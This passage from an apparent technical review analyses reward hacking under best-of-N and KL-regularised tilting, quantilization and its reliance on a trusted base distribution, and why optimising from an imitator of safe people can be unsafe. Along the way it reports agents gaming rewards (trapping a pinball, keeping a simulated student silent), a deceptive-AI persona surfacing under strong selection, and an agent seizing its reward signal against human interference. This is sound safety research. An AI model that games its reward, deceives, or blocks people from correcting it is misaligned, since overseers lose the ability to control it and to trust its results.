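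The theorem shows only that these low-KL policies exist, and the reward tilt behaves differently. For a truly heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist. A real language model has a limited answer length, so Z is finite, but a few answers with mistakenly extreme rewards can dominate it even when β is large. In the power-law example, answers that score above 1,000 have a total base probability of one in a billion. At β = 10, their multiplier is at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so they receive practically all of the tilted probability, and the KL divergence is at least 20 nats.

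Bounding rewards prevents the problem but can introduce another error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent whose developer clips its rewards to a fixed range. The agent has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both fall below that range.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores were roughly normal for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but ambiguous for random strings of tokens. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found none that would make the theorem's construction work. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't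 prove that the errors are light-tailed.

Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward is unbounded. Unlike the result about low-KL policies, this one requires independence, which seems to fail in practice. For example, compliance raises a harmful answer's proxy score and also makes the answer harmful.

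A counterexample shows how much depends on the error being independent of the true reward. Let the true reward V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true reward. But among answers with a proxy score above 6, mediocre answers with a lucky error outnumber answers that are actually that good by more than a million to one. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected answers approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, the source of the example, gives the limit as zero, but mediocre answers with V close to 1 need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold, so they come to dominate.) The cause is the same as in the Gaussian table, since here the mediocre answers have the wider spread of scores.

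### When true reward rises and then falls

The pattern of true reward rising and then falling has been familiar since Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained proxy reward models on labels from a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. As they optimised further against a proxy, the gold score eventually fell. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes this decline to dependence between the proxy's error and true reward, though it acknowledges that the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails than the open models it tested.

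Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied the same pattern for methods that leave the model's weights alone. They treat true reward as a function of an answer's percentile on the proxy scale and distinguish four cases as selection gets stronger:

- True reward rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
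- It falls and then rises.
- It falls from the start.

Their main theorem rules out any other case for best-of-N and for exponential families such as the reward tilt, as long as the true reward is bounded.

As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of the proxy or between the 99.8th and 99.99th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward of best-of-N is then 0.10 at N = 1, 0.42 at N = 10, 0.18 at N = 100, 0.77 at N = 1,000 and almost zero at N = 100,000, so it changes direction three times. The proof uses a theorem about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign, but applies it to a function that changes with N. The conclusion holds if true reward, as a function of the proxy percentile, has at most one turning point. Without an assumption like this, a test at moderate N can't establish what happens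 at larger N.

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues introduced the proxy's errors themselves. They drew 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt from Pythia-1.4B and used the scores from a reward model of the same size as the proxy. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except for the top-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When only the top 5% of answers were affected, a well-chosen selection strength gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around N = 50. One would expect the errors to matter by about then, since the highest-scoring of 50 draws comes from the top 5% of answers 92% of the time.

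The second experiment used proxies with errors that arose in training. The base model was a Pythia 1.4B supervised model, with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The true reward came from AlpacaRM, an established reward model. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies of 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, sometimes with 25% of the labels corrupted. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak without the decline. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the unmodified base model was the best choice. Because the proxies were very small and the true reward measured general quality, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't indicate how often a modern reward model favours harm.

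Khalaf and colleagues find the best selection strength by taking a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and solving for the point at which the true reward stops rising. A stronger reward model or a language model judge can supply the true scores for general quality. The method is harder to apply to rare harms, because a calibration sample of a few thousand answers may contain no harmful answer with a high proxy score.

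In Faria and Smith's tests on ordinary benchmarks, best-of-N's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose with more draws and then fell. With a general-purpose reward model and 1,024 answers per question, best-of-N averaged 53.5% over five benchmarks. A vote among the same number of answers, which ignored the reward model, averaged 62.3%, and QAlign averaged 67.1%. A developer who raises N to improve quality also gives errors in the reward model more influence. QAlign avoids this because its β stays fixed, but a fixed β protects only if its value was safe to begin with.

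### From reward error to lost true reward

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by tilting with a proxy. Let e(y) be the proxy reward of an answer minus its true reward, and let π* be the distribution obtained by tilting with the true reward. Tilting with the proxy gives

π_proxy(y) ∝ π*(y) · exp(e(y)/β)

so the error acts as a second reward, applied at the same strength. The expected loss of true reward is

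−Cov(r*, exp(e/β)) / E[exp(e/β)]

where r* is the true reward and both the covariance and the average are over answers drawn from π*. An error that is the same for every answer therefore costs nothing, while overrating bad answers is expensive, and the cost can grow exponentially as β falls.

They also prove an upper bound on the loss. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the loss is at most

(exp(2B/β)/β) · (standard deviation of r*) · (root-mean-square error of the proxy)

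with the last two quantities measured on base answers. This shows that a sufficiently accurate proxy causes little loss, but the required accuracy can be extreme. Suppose that safe answers have a true reward of 0 and harmful ones −5, and that the proxy is right about the safe answers but gives the harmful ones +5. With p = 0.001, the root-mean-square error is only 0.32, which looks small on a ten-point scale. At β = 1 the tilt nevertheless produces the 13% harmful mass calculated earlier, and a loss of 0.65 points. The bound allows a loss of about 1,100 points, although the scale has only ten, so it provides no useful guarantee here.

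Averaging several reward models can reduce the loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n independently trained models with bounded rewards, if their errors average to zero across training runs. That condition fails when every model learns the same preference for compliance from the same data. Another possible remedy is to subtract a penalty where the models disagree, but this can't catch errors on which they all agree. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured each method's gain with the same reward model that the method was optimising, so their experiments don't show how large such errors are.

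### When a stronger tilt is safer

These worries do not apply if every harmful answer scores at least g points below every safe one. The amplification factor is then at most exp(−g/β), so a stronger tilt is safer.

A stronger tilt cannot increase the harmful mass if the share of harmful answers never increases with the reward, so that answers scoring 3 are harmful no more often than answers scoring 2, and so on up the scale. This condition is weaker than perfect separation, and it is enough because a stronger tilt moves probability towards higher rewards. The same result holds for best-of-N as N grows. Gaussian rewards meet the condition when harmful answers have the lower mean and the two groups have equal standard deviations, as in the last column of the table.

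A developer can look for violations by sorting base answers by reward and measuring the share of harmful ones at each level. The highest levels matter most, but few answers reach them. In the example where the means are equal and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, harmful answers make up 0.1% of all answers, 0.7% of those scoring above 2 and 42% of those scoring above 4. A sample of 10,000 draws should yield about 230 answers above 2, one or two of them harmful, and probably none above 4. Collecting 100 answers above 4 would take about 1.8 million draws. It may be more efficient to write harmful answers, make them as detailed, confident and obliging as possible, and check whether any of them outscores a plain refusal.

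## Why does quantilization need a trusted base distribution?

A search for harmful answers with high rewards will always miss some. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 to limit how often an AI system takes harmful actions that its designers failed to foresee. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it crashes the market. The limit holds no matter how wrong the utility function is, but it is useful only if actions drawn from the base distribution are rarely harmful.

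### The definition and the limit on cost

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For a language model, an action is an answer and its utility is the proxy reward. With q = 1, the quantilizer just samples from the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser that takes the highest-utility action in the base distribution's support. In between, the probability of action a is

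Q(a) = π0(a)/q if a ranks above the cut-off, and 0 if it ranks below

and an action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the base distribution. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ_a Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ_a π0(a)·c(a)/q = E_π0[c]/q

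The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the probability of a catastrophe under a q-quantilizer is at most p/q, where p is its probability under the base distribution.

Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected utility while keeping the expected cost within 1/q times the base's for every possible cost function. Since the whole cost might fall on a single action, a method that meets this condition can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base. A quantilizer gets the most utility under that cap by raising the best actions to it, one after another, until the probabilities sum to 1. This result assumes that the designer knows nothing about the costs except their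 average under the base. A designer who knows which actions are dangerous can do better by ruling them out.

### A cut-off instead of a tilt

Like a reward tilt, a quantilizer can only reweight actions that the base distribution already contains. But it uses only their ranking by reward, so an enormous reward counts for no more than one just above the cut-off. In the barking dog example, a 0.5-quantilizer recommends the talk with the neighbour 60% of the time and earplugs 40%, and never recommends the poisoned meat, which ranks last. If the reward model mistakenly gave the poisoned meat a score of 10, the quantilizer would recommend it 20% of the time, twice as often as the base model. The tilt at β = 1 would recommend it 99.8% of the time.

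Best-of-N is roughly a quantilizer with q = 1/N and the same cap, but its cut-off is less sharp. The best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% of the base distribution about 37% of the time.

*Quantilization*, an overview page on the AI safety and rationality forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem. For a language model that can produce many answers, though, the selection step is easy, and the much harder problem is finding a base distribution that deserves trust.

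### How much rests on the base

Suppose that a base distribution causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000 per decision. The risk gets that high only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%. If catastrophic actions are as common there as elsewhere, the risk stays at one in a million.

If a model trained to reproduce that base distribution causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 decisions, the limit rises to 10% per decision, or 1,000 expected catastrophes in 10,000 decisions. At q = 0.001 the limit is 100%, so it gives no protection. The quantilizer's procedure would not reveal the problem, because it never measures harm. Even after testing 10,000 draws from the base and finding them all harmless, the base's catastrophe probability p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which at q = 0.01 allows a risk of 3% per decision.

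*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the idea to choosing from a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. Choosing only from the top-ranked apples weakens this protection. If one apple in 10,000 is rotten, a random pick from the whole heap has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rotten, but a random pick from the top 1% has a 1 in 100 chance if the rotten apple is among them.

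*Embedded Agency* also warns that q acts as a knob which seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose that utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, whose average hidden cost is k. A q-quantilizer then has an average utility of 1 − q/2 and a hidden cost of at most k/q, so its true utility is at least

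1 − q/2 − k/q

This guarantee is highest at q = √(2k). A designer who believes that k is 0.0002 would choose q = 0.02 and expect a true utility of at least 0.98. If k is actually 0.2, the guarantee at q = 0.02 is −9, while copying the base would guarantee 0.3. The measured utility is 0.99 in either case, so the designer can't use it to detect the mistake.

Work on best-of-N relies on a similar assumption. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-N as vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical samples from the base model. It proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. The penalty steers selection away from answers that the reward model scores unreliably, but it won't remove harmful answers that are typical of the base model.

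Some base policies are too unsafe for Taylor's cap to be useful. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, the unsteered policy completed its task safely 43.8% of the time and had a violation rate of 10.3%. Soft selection among 75 candidate actions raised safe completion by about 8 or 9 points in some settings. Selection from an imperfect base can therefore help if the scores are good enough, but Taylor's cap would not have guaranteed that improvement. Even if quantilization were applied to whole runs of the robot, a q of 0.1 would put the cap on the violation rate above 100%.

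### Where would a trusted distribution come from?

Nobody can write down a trusted distribution for a task of any complexity, since they would have to assign a probability to every possible action. A uniform distribution is easy to write down, but it doesn't reflect which actions people avoid. If 90 of 100 possible outcomes are open only to an agent that prevents people from switching it off, a uniform draw picks one of those 90 nine times in ten, so randomness doesn't make an agent safe by itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends its results about power-seeking to quantilizers with a uniform base.

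Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. Taken literally, this could leave the quantilizer nothing to choose from, because an excellent predictor of one person in one situation might give nearly all the probability to a single action. One could vary the situation slightly, for instance by presenting the options in a different order, and collect the resulting actions. A language model already has plenty of variety because it has learned from text by a great many people, but some of those people are careless or malicious.

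In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn examines a quantilizer built from such a model. He gets the base distribution by telling the model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish a task and asking it to describe how. The model may still produce the plan of someone who only thinks of themselves as good. If 1% of the sampled people are reckless, and one in 1,000 of their plans is catastrophic, the base probability of catastrophe, p, is one in 100,000 even if everyone else is safe. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's probability of catastrophe is then at most one in 1,000 per decision. The actual probability may well be close to that limit, because ignoring side effects often makes a plan look more effective. Even if every person in the data is careful, the model has to predict what they would do in unfamiliar situations, and any catastrophic predictions add to p.

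Jermyn thinks asking for rare ability adds another danger. A prompt for an extremely capable biologist might yield a person whose invention does great good but also makes engineered pandemics easier. Stronger selection could favour biologists more capable than any alive today, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable and good human biologist. Training text contains stories about such AIs, so a model can in principle write as one.

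How serious this is depends on how rare the ability is compared with the deceptive character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes as a deceptive AI in one answer in ten million, and that such answers always show the required ability. If one human answer in 1,000 also shows it, selecting for the ability gives a set in which about one answer in 10,000 is written as a deceptive AI. If only one human answer in a million shows it, the share is about 9%. The arithmetic is the same whether the selection comes from a prompt or from a utility cut-off. A prompt that picks out one answer in a million selects as strongly as a quantilizer with q = one in a million, but a developer who treats the prompted model as the base and counts only the later cut-off will miss the risk that comes from the prompt.

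Jermyn concludes that quantilization adds little to a generative model, because it becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful. He also objects to the amount of computation it requires. Selecting the best of 100 answers gives only about 6.6 bits of optimisation (log₂ 100), and selecting the best of a million gives about 20. He suspects that the computation would be better used to train a bigger model for longer.

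One commenter replied that quantilizers should be safer than systems that search directly for the highest-utility action, provided that the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. They were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter thus answered the charge that quantilization is pointless, but conceded that plain imitation is safer in the worst case. The commenter also thought that an unsafe training distribution was a bigger worry than the statistical risk added by filtering. The examples above support that view, since underestimating the base's risk by a factor of a thousand cancels the safety gained by raising q from 0.001 to 1.

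The same commenter suggested avoiding the repeated sampling by training a second model on the filtered answers. This would take less computation, but the second model would only approximate the quantilizer, so the cap of 1/q would no longer be guaranteed. Another proposal in the discussion was to feed a model's outputs back into its training, so that what it predicts for a pretty good biologist gradually improves. Jermyn still worried that a continuous path might lead from an average human to a dangerous model. The caps also multiply across rounds, so after three rounds that each keep the top tenth, an action could be 1,000 times more likely than at the start, even if every round of training is perfect.

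### When only harmful actions score well

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a situation in which every action with high utility causes serious hidden harm. A quantilizer does badly there because all the actions in the top fraction it samples from are harmful. *The murderous shortcut* gives a similar example, in which an AI has to cure cancer and most of the plans that would succeed are unsafe.

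This is consistent with Taylor's limit. If catastrophic actions have a base probability of one in a million, they can make up at most one in 10,000 of the top 1%. They can dominate only if q is about as small as their base probability. Suppose that one in a billion plans from the base distribution is a safe cure for cancer and one in a million is a lethal cure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is safe but will almost never find a cure. With q = one in a million, it will choose mostly lethal plans. No value of q gives a good chance of a safe cure, because lethal cures outnumber safe ones by a thousand to one.

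The critique therefore holds for tasks in which good solutions are much rarer than harmful ones that look as good, but not for easier tasks. A person might write a decent reply to a complaint once in five attempts, and choosing from the top fifth then multiplies any risk by at most five. Armstrong himself suggested making safe success more common, for example by asking for a single paperclip, capping the utility at one, and leaving suitable machinery nearby. Many safe plans would then reach the maximum, and a quantilizer would have a good chance of choosing one, but it is harder to arrange a difficult research problem this way.

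### Harmless steps that add up to harm

The cap of 1/q applies to a single decision. When a quantilizer makes T decisions in a row, the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of up to (1/q)^T. If each decision does harm on its own and the harms add up, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. But harm may also come from a combination of steps that are harmless individually.

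Taylor constructed an extreme example in which a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Unknown to the designer, another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs them as a program. With q = 0.5, each trade the quantilizer makes is only twice as likely as under the base distribution, yet the quantilizer could choose every trade freely, and the trades could form the code of a dangerous AI. The scenario is far-fetched, but ordinary plans also consist of many unremarkable steps.

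For a language model, it matters whether the cut-off applies to single tokens or to whole answers. Discarding the lowest-ranked 1% of the probability at each token could make a particular thousand-token answer about 23,000 times likelier, whereas best-of-100 on whole answers can make an answer at most 100 times likelier.

Choosing whole sequences at once restores the original limit but gives up some utility. Suppose an agent makes two independent choices, each with utility uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. Taking the top eighth of options for each choice yields an average total utility of 1.875, but can make a harmful pair 64 times more likely than under the base. Taking the top eighth of pairs lowers the average to 1.67 and limits the increase to a factor of 8. Treating weeks of an agent's actions as one sequence is much harder, because the designer would need a trusted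 distribution over whole weeks of work.

A quantilizer could also hand its task to a maximiser in a single step. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution. This holds if delegation is rare in the base distribution, but programmers run optimisation software all the time, so delegation would not be bizarre under a distribution learned from them. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep using quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

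### When is quantilization the right choice?

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out conditions under which a quantilizer gives a better guarantee than imitation or direct optimisation. Carey splits true performance into an explicit reward U, which the designer specified, and an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, which he calls k-adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but should still follow it when demonstrating the task.

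Which method is best in the worst case depends on how good or bad the hidden consequences can be:

- If I is never above zero but can be arbitrarily negative, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee for a suitable q. This is Taylor's setting.
- If I can't fall below some −c but can be arbitrarily good, the best guarantee comes from either optimising U outright or imitating the demonstrations, depending on c and k.
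- If I has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

Hidden benefits can offset hidden harm in the average, making the harm harder to notice. Suppose that the top 1% of actions each do 99 points of unseen harm, while the other 99% each do one point of unseen good. The average under the base distribution is zero, so the demonstrations look fine, but a 0.01-quantilizer does 99 points of harm every time. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

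Taylor's guarantee holds however large the hidden costs of single actions are, as long as none is negative and their average under the base distribution is known. A commenter on Jermyn's post argued that the guarantee requires an upper bound on the cost of each action. In practice, such a bound is needed to estimate the average from a sample, because one action with a very high cost that never appeared in the sample could account for most of the true average.

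In his post *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey considered which of these cases resembles real tasks. For a fully general, autonomous system he thought that unseen consequences could be enormously good or bad, which leaves imitation as the only method with a guarantee. Quantilization might suit narrower tasks if they meet four conditions:

- Doing better than a human by a small factor 1/q is enough.
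- The utility function and the demonstrations together contain everything important.
- The system doesn't make large unseen benefits rarer.
- Utility rises steeply enough among ordinary actions to justify leaving the base at all.

A discussion under the post shows how the second condition can fail. Suppose a school hires at random from teachers whose pupils score above some threshold. This works if only a few teachers get their scores by teaching to the test. But Carey pointed out that all the teachers might exploit the metric as far as they can, and then the base distribution puts no useful limit on hidden loss. Demonstrations are more trustworthy when the demonstrators had no stake in the proxy.

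### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks in which the explicit reward differed from true performance. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach a finish line quickly, but the explicit reward was how far right the car was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the explicit reward was how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the game's score, while true performance included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

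Carey built each quantilizer by training a network to imitate the top fraction q of human demonstrations, ranked by explicit reward, with q as low as 0.01. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximised the explicit reward. These agents exploited their rewards as expected. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

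The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximisers in all three tasks, but did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is accurate only for the comparison with maximisers. Most of the improvement over maximisers could have come from staying close to human play, which an imitator also does.

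The results also didn't match the theory. Taylor's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, the one task whose implicit reward had an upper limit, but the clearest success was in Hopper. A shortage of demonstrations may be part of the reason. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper, 901 for Mountain Car and 380 for Video Pinball, so the top 1% contained about 38, nine and four respectively. Four games are too few for a network to learn much pinball. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer with access to the whole base distribution, but Carey's networks had to approximate one from these samples.

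## Is a model that imitates safe people safe to optimise from?

The most practical way to get a trusted distribution is to train a model to imitate careful people, but the model only approximates them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that this makes the model dangerous to optimise from, even if the people themselves would never cause harm.

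Their worry is about optimisation, not imitation itself. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. But developers have a reason to go beyond imitation. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out, nothing suggests a pure imitator would become more capable than the people it imitates.

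### A small error in the wrong direction

An imitator learns by raising the probability it gives to what the demonstrators did. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) sets out the standard result that this is the same as minimising KL(trusted‖imitator), an average over what the trusted people do. Safety depends on KL(optimised‖trusted), an average over what the optimised policy does. A developer can also cap KL(optimised‖imitator), but KL(optimised‖trusted) can still be large even when the other two divergences are small.

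Cohen and his co-authors prove this with an example that has only two outcomes, one safe and one harmful. The trusted people never choose the harmful one. For some small number ε, the imitator chooses it with probability ε/2, and the optimised policy is identical to the imitator. Then

KL(optimised‖imitator) = 0

KL(trusted‖imitator) = −log(1 − ε/2) ≤ ε

KL(optimised‖trusted) = ∞

The last divergence is infinite because the optimised policy sometimes does what the trusted people never do. With ε = 0.01, the imitator causes harm once in 200 decisions, but its training error is only 0.005 nats.

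Optimisation can make a much smaller error serious. If the imitator gives harmful behaviour a probability of one in a million and is otherwise perfect, its training error is a millionth of a nat. Optimising with a budget of ten nats can still raise that probability to 76%, as calculated earlier. The training objective encourages this kind of error, because the error is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to something the demonstrators did even once, but barely increases if it adds a rare action they never take.

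*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds the divergence in the other direction, KL(imitator‖expert). Its imitator counts the expert's past actions in each situation and mixes in a smoothing distribution. The bound tightens with more data for a situation, so it is loose in situations the expert has never faced. The proof also requires the smoothing distribution to have a finite divergence from the expert, which fails if the smoothing allows an action the expert never takes.

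### What a careful imitator can't rule out

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program of L bits starts with weight 2^(−L), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. After each observed action, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that action. It predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.

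Suppose that the imitator has learned from a long record of trusted behaviour, and that an agent now maximises a utility function U while staying close to the imitator. Let E be an event that has never happened before and is easy to describe. For a model whose training data end in 2026, the arrival of 2027 would be such an event. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis and construct a twin, which makes the same predictions until E happens. From then on, the twin predicts that the demonstrators will follow a near-optimal policy for U.
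2. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the twin and the original make identical predictions, so the data change both weights by the same factor.
4. Every hypothesis has a twin, so when E happens, the twins together hold more than 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions more than 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it.

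The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is thus always below Δ · log 2, which gives

KL(near-optimal‖imitator) < Δ · log 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and d is a constant for the code that searches through policies. The number u tells the search when to stop. It is the value the policy should reach, multiplied by the probability that the imitator's hypotheses gave to the history so far, and one can choose the target value so that u is short to write down. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. That gives a looser bound, but it is still true.)

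The bound includes neither the amount of training data nor the demonstrators' safety. If Δ were 30 bits, the imitator would give the near-optimal policy a weight of about one in a billion once E happened, and an agent with a KL budget of 21 nats could follow that policy every time. The agent can also keep its whole budget until E happens by copying the imitator exactly, because its total KL divergence is the sum of the divergence at each step and exact copying adds none.

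If an agent's constraint permits a near-optimal policy, the agent will achieve at least that policy's utility. This is dangerous if near-maximal utility requires unsafe behaviour, which is a further assumption. Cohen and his co-authors have in mind an agent that could maximise its reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. The theorem doesn't prove that such a strategy exists for a given task, or that the agent is clever enough to find it.

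The theorem also doesn't establish that budgets of 10 or 20 nats are dangerous. Cohen and his co-authors call d small, but it has to cover a search tree and Bayes' rule. Even a 125-byte program, which is very short for that purpose, is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. However, a developer who allows an average of 0.01 nats per token has allowed 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens, and a software agent can easily write that many on a long task.

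Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors. Cohen and his co-authors cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. But nothing guarantees that a trained network gives the twins a weight of 2^(−Δ). It might give strange behaviour far less probability than an ideal reasoner would, because it has learned that people behave much the same in new situations, or far more, because it predicts people badly in those situations. The theorem therefore sets no numerical limit for a language model. It does show that even ideal reasoning from unlimited safe data would not make the imitator safe to optimise from, so better prediction alone can't be relied on to solve the problem.

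Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would not help either. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a cap of 0.01, an agent could move 1% of its probability to the outcome with the highest utility, even if a perfectly trustworthy base policy gave that outcome no probability. A finite KL divergence from the base policy at least prevents the agent from giving any probability to such outcomes.

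### Why more data helps so slowly

More data can increase the penalty on the near-optimal policy only by making new events harder to describe. Each new event that passes without a change in behaviour eliminates the twins that predicted one, but the twins that predict a change at the next new event keep their share of the weight.

Cohen and his co-authors prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "it is now time step T". Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a future time step that is easy to describe.

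As a rough illustration, take the next time step that is a power of ten. After a million steps it is 10⁷, and after a trillion it is 10¹³. Writing the exponent 13 takes about one more bit than writing 7, so a million times as much data adds less than one nat to the bound. An agent might wait a very long time for the next power of ten, and the simplest events in the proof may be too far in the future ever to matter. But new events of other kinds also occur. Cohen and his co-authors mention that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

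### From one answer to a long task

For a single answer, a reward tilt achieves the highest average reward of any policy at a given KL divergence from the imitator. If the KL limit exceeds Δ · log 2, the tilt that reaches the limit does at least as well as the near-optimal policy in the theorem. The tilt multiplies a harmful answer's base probability by the same factor whether that probability comes from something a demonstrator once did or only from the imitator's uncertainty.

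An agent that acts over many steps also receives observations, which it can influence but not choose. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) gives the form of the best policy in this setting. In the notation used here, it is

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) · exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

where s is the situation, Q(s,a) is the expected future value of action a, and V(s) = β · log Σ_a π0(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β). Values of later situations already include the cost of later divergence from the base. If the environment responds predictably, the V terms cancel from one step to the next, and the result is an ordinary tilt over whole runs.

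Tilting whole runs gives the wrong answer when the environment is random. Suppose the base policy chooses equally often between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Both have an average reward of 1, so the best policy at β = 1 still chooses them equally often. If we instead simulated whole runs, weighted each by exp(reward), and copied the first action, the agent would gamble 99.9% of the time. The lucky runs get enormous weight, as if the agent could choose the gamble's outcome as well as its own action. The agent would use nearly 0.7 nats of its budget without increasing its average reward.

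The theorem uses a divergence that covers only the agent's actions and takes its largest value over all possible sequences of observations, so the measure doesn't depend on luck. This is stricter than an average because the agent has to stay close to the imitator whatever it observes.

### The experiment with Mixtral

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and his co-authors trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base policy was Mistral's pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B, which also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

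A conventional per-token penalty was hard to tune. When the penalty was low, the agent ignored it once it had found a high-reward strategy, and when it was high, the agent never learned anything. Cohen and his co-authors instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation and let it choose how much of the remainder to use on the next token. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

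The agents drifted towards saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and empty turns used very few tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 1 point, while an empty exchange takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5. A 256-token conversation would then earn about 6 points if every exchange were friendly and 16 if every exchange were empty. The 20-nat agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for that change, and they did not always manage to keep the student silent, but they used nearly all of it on the same strategy.

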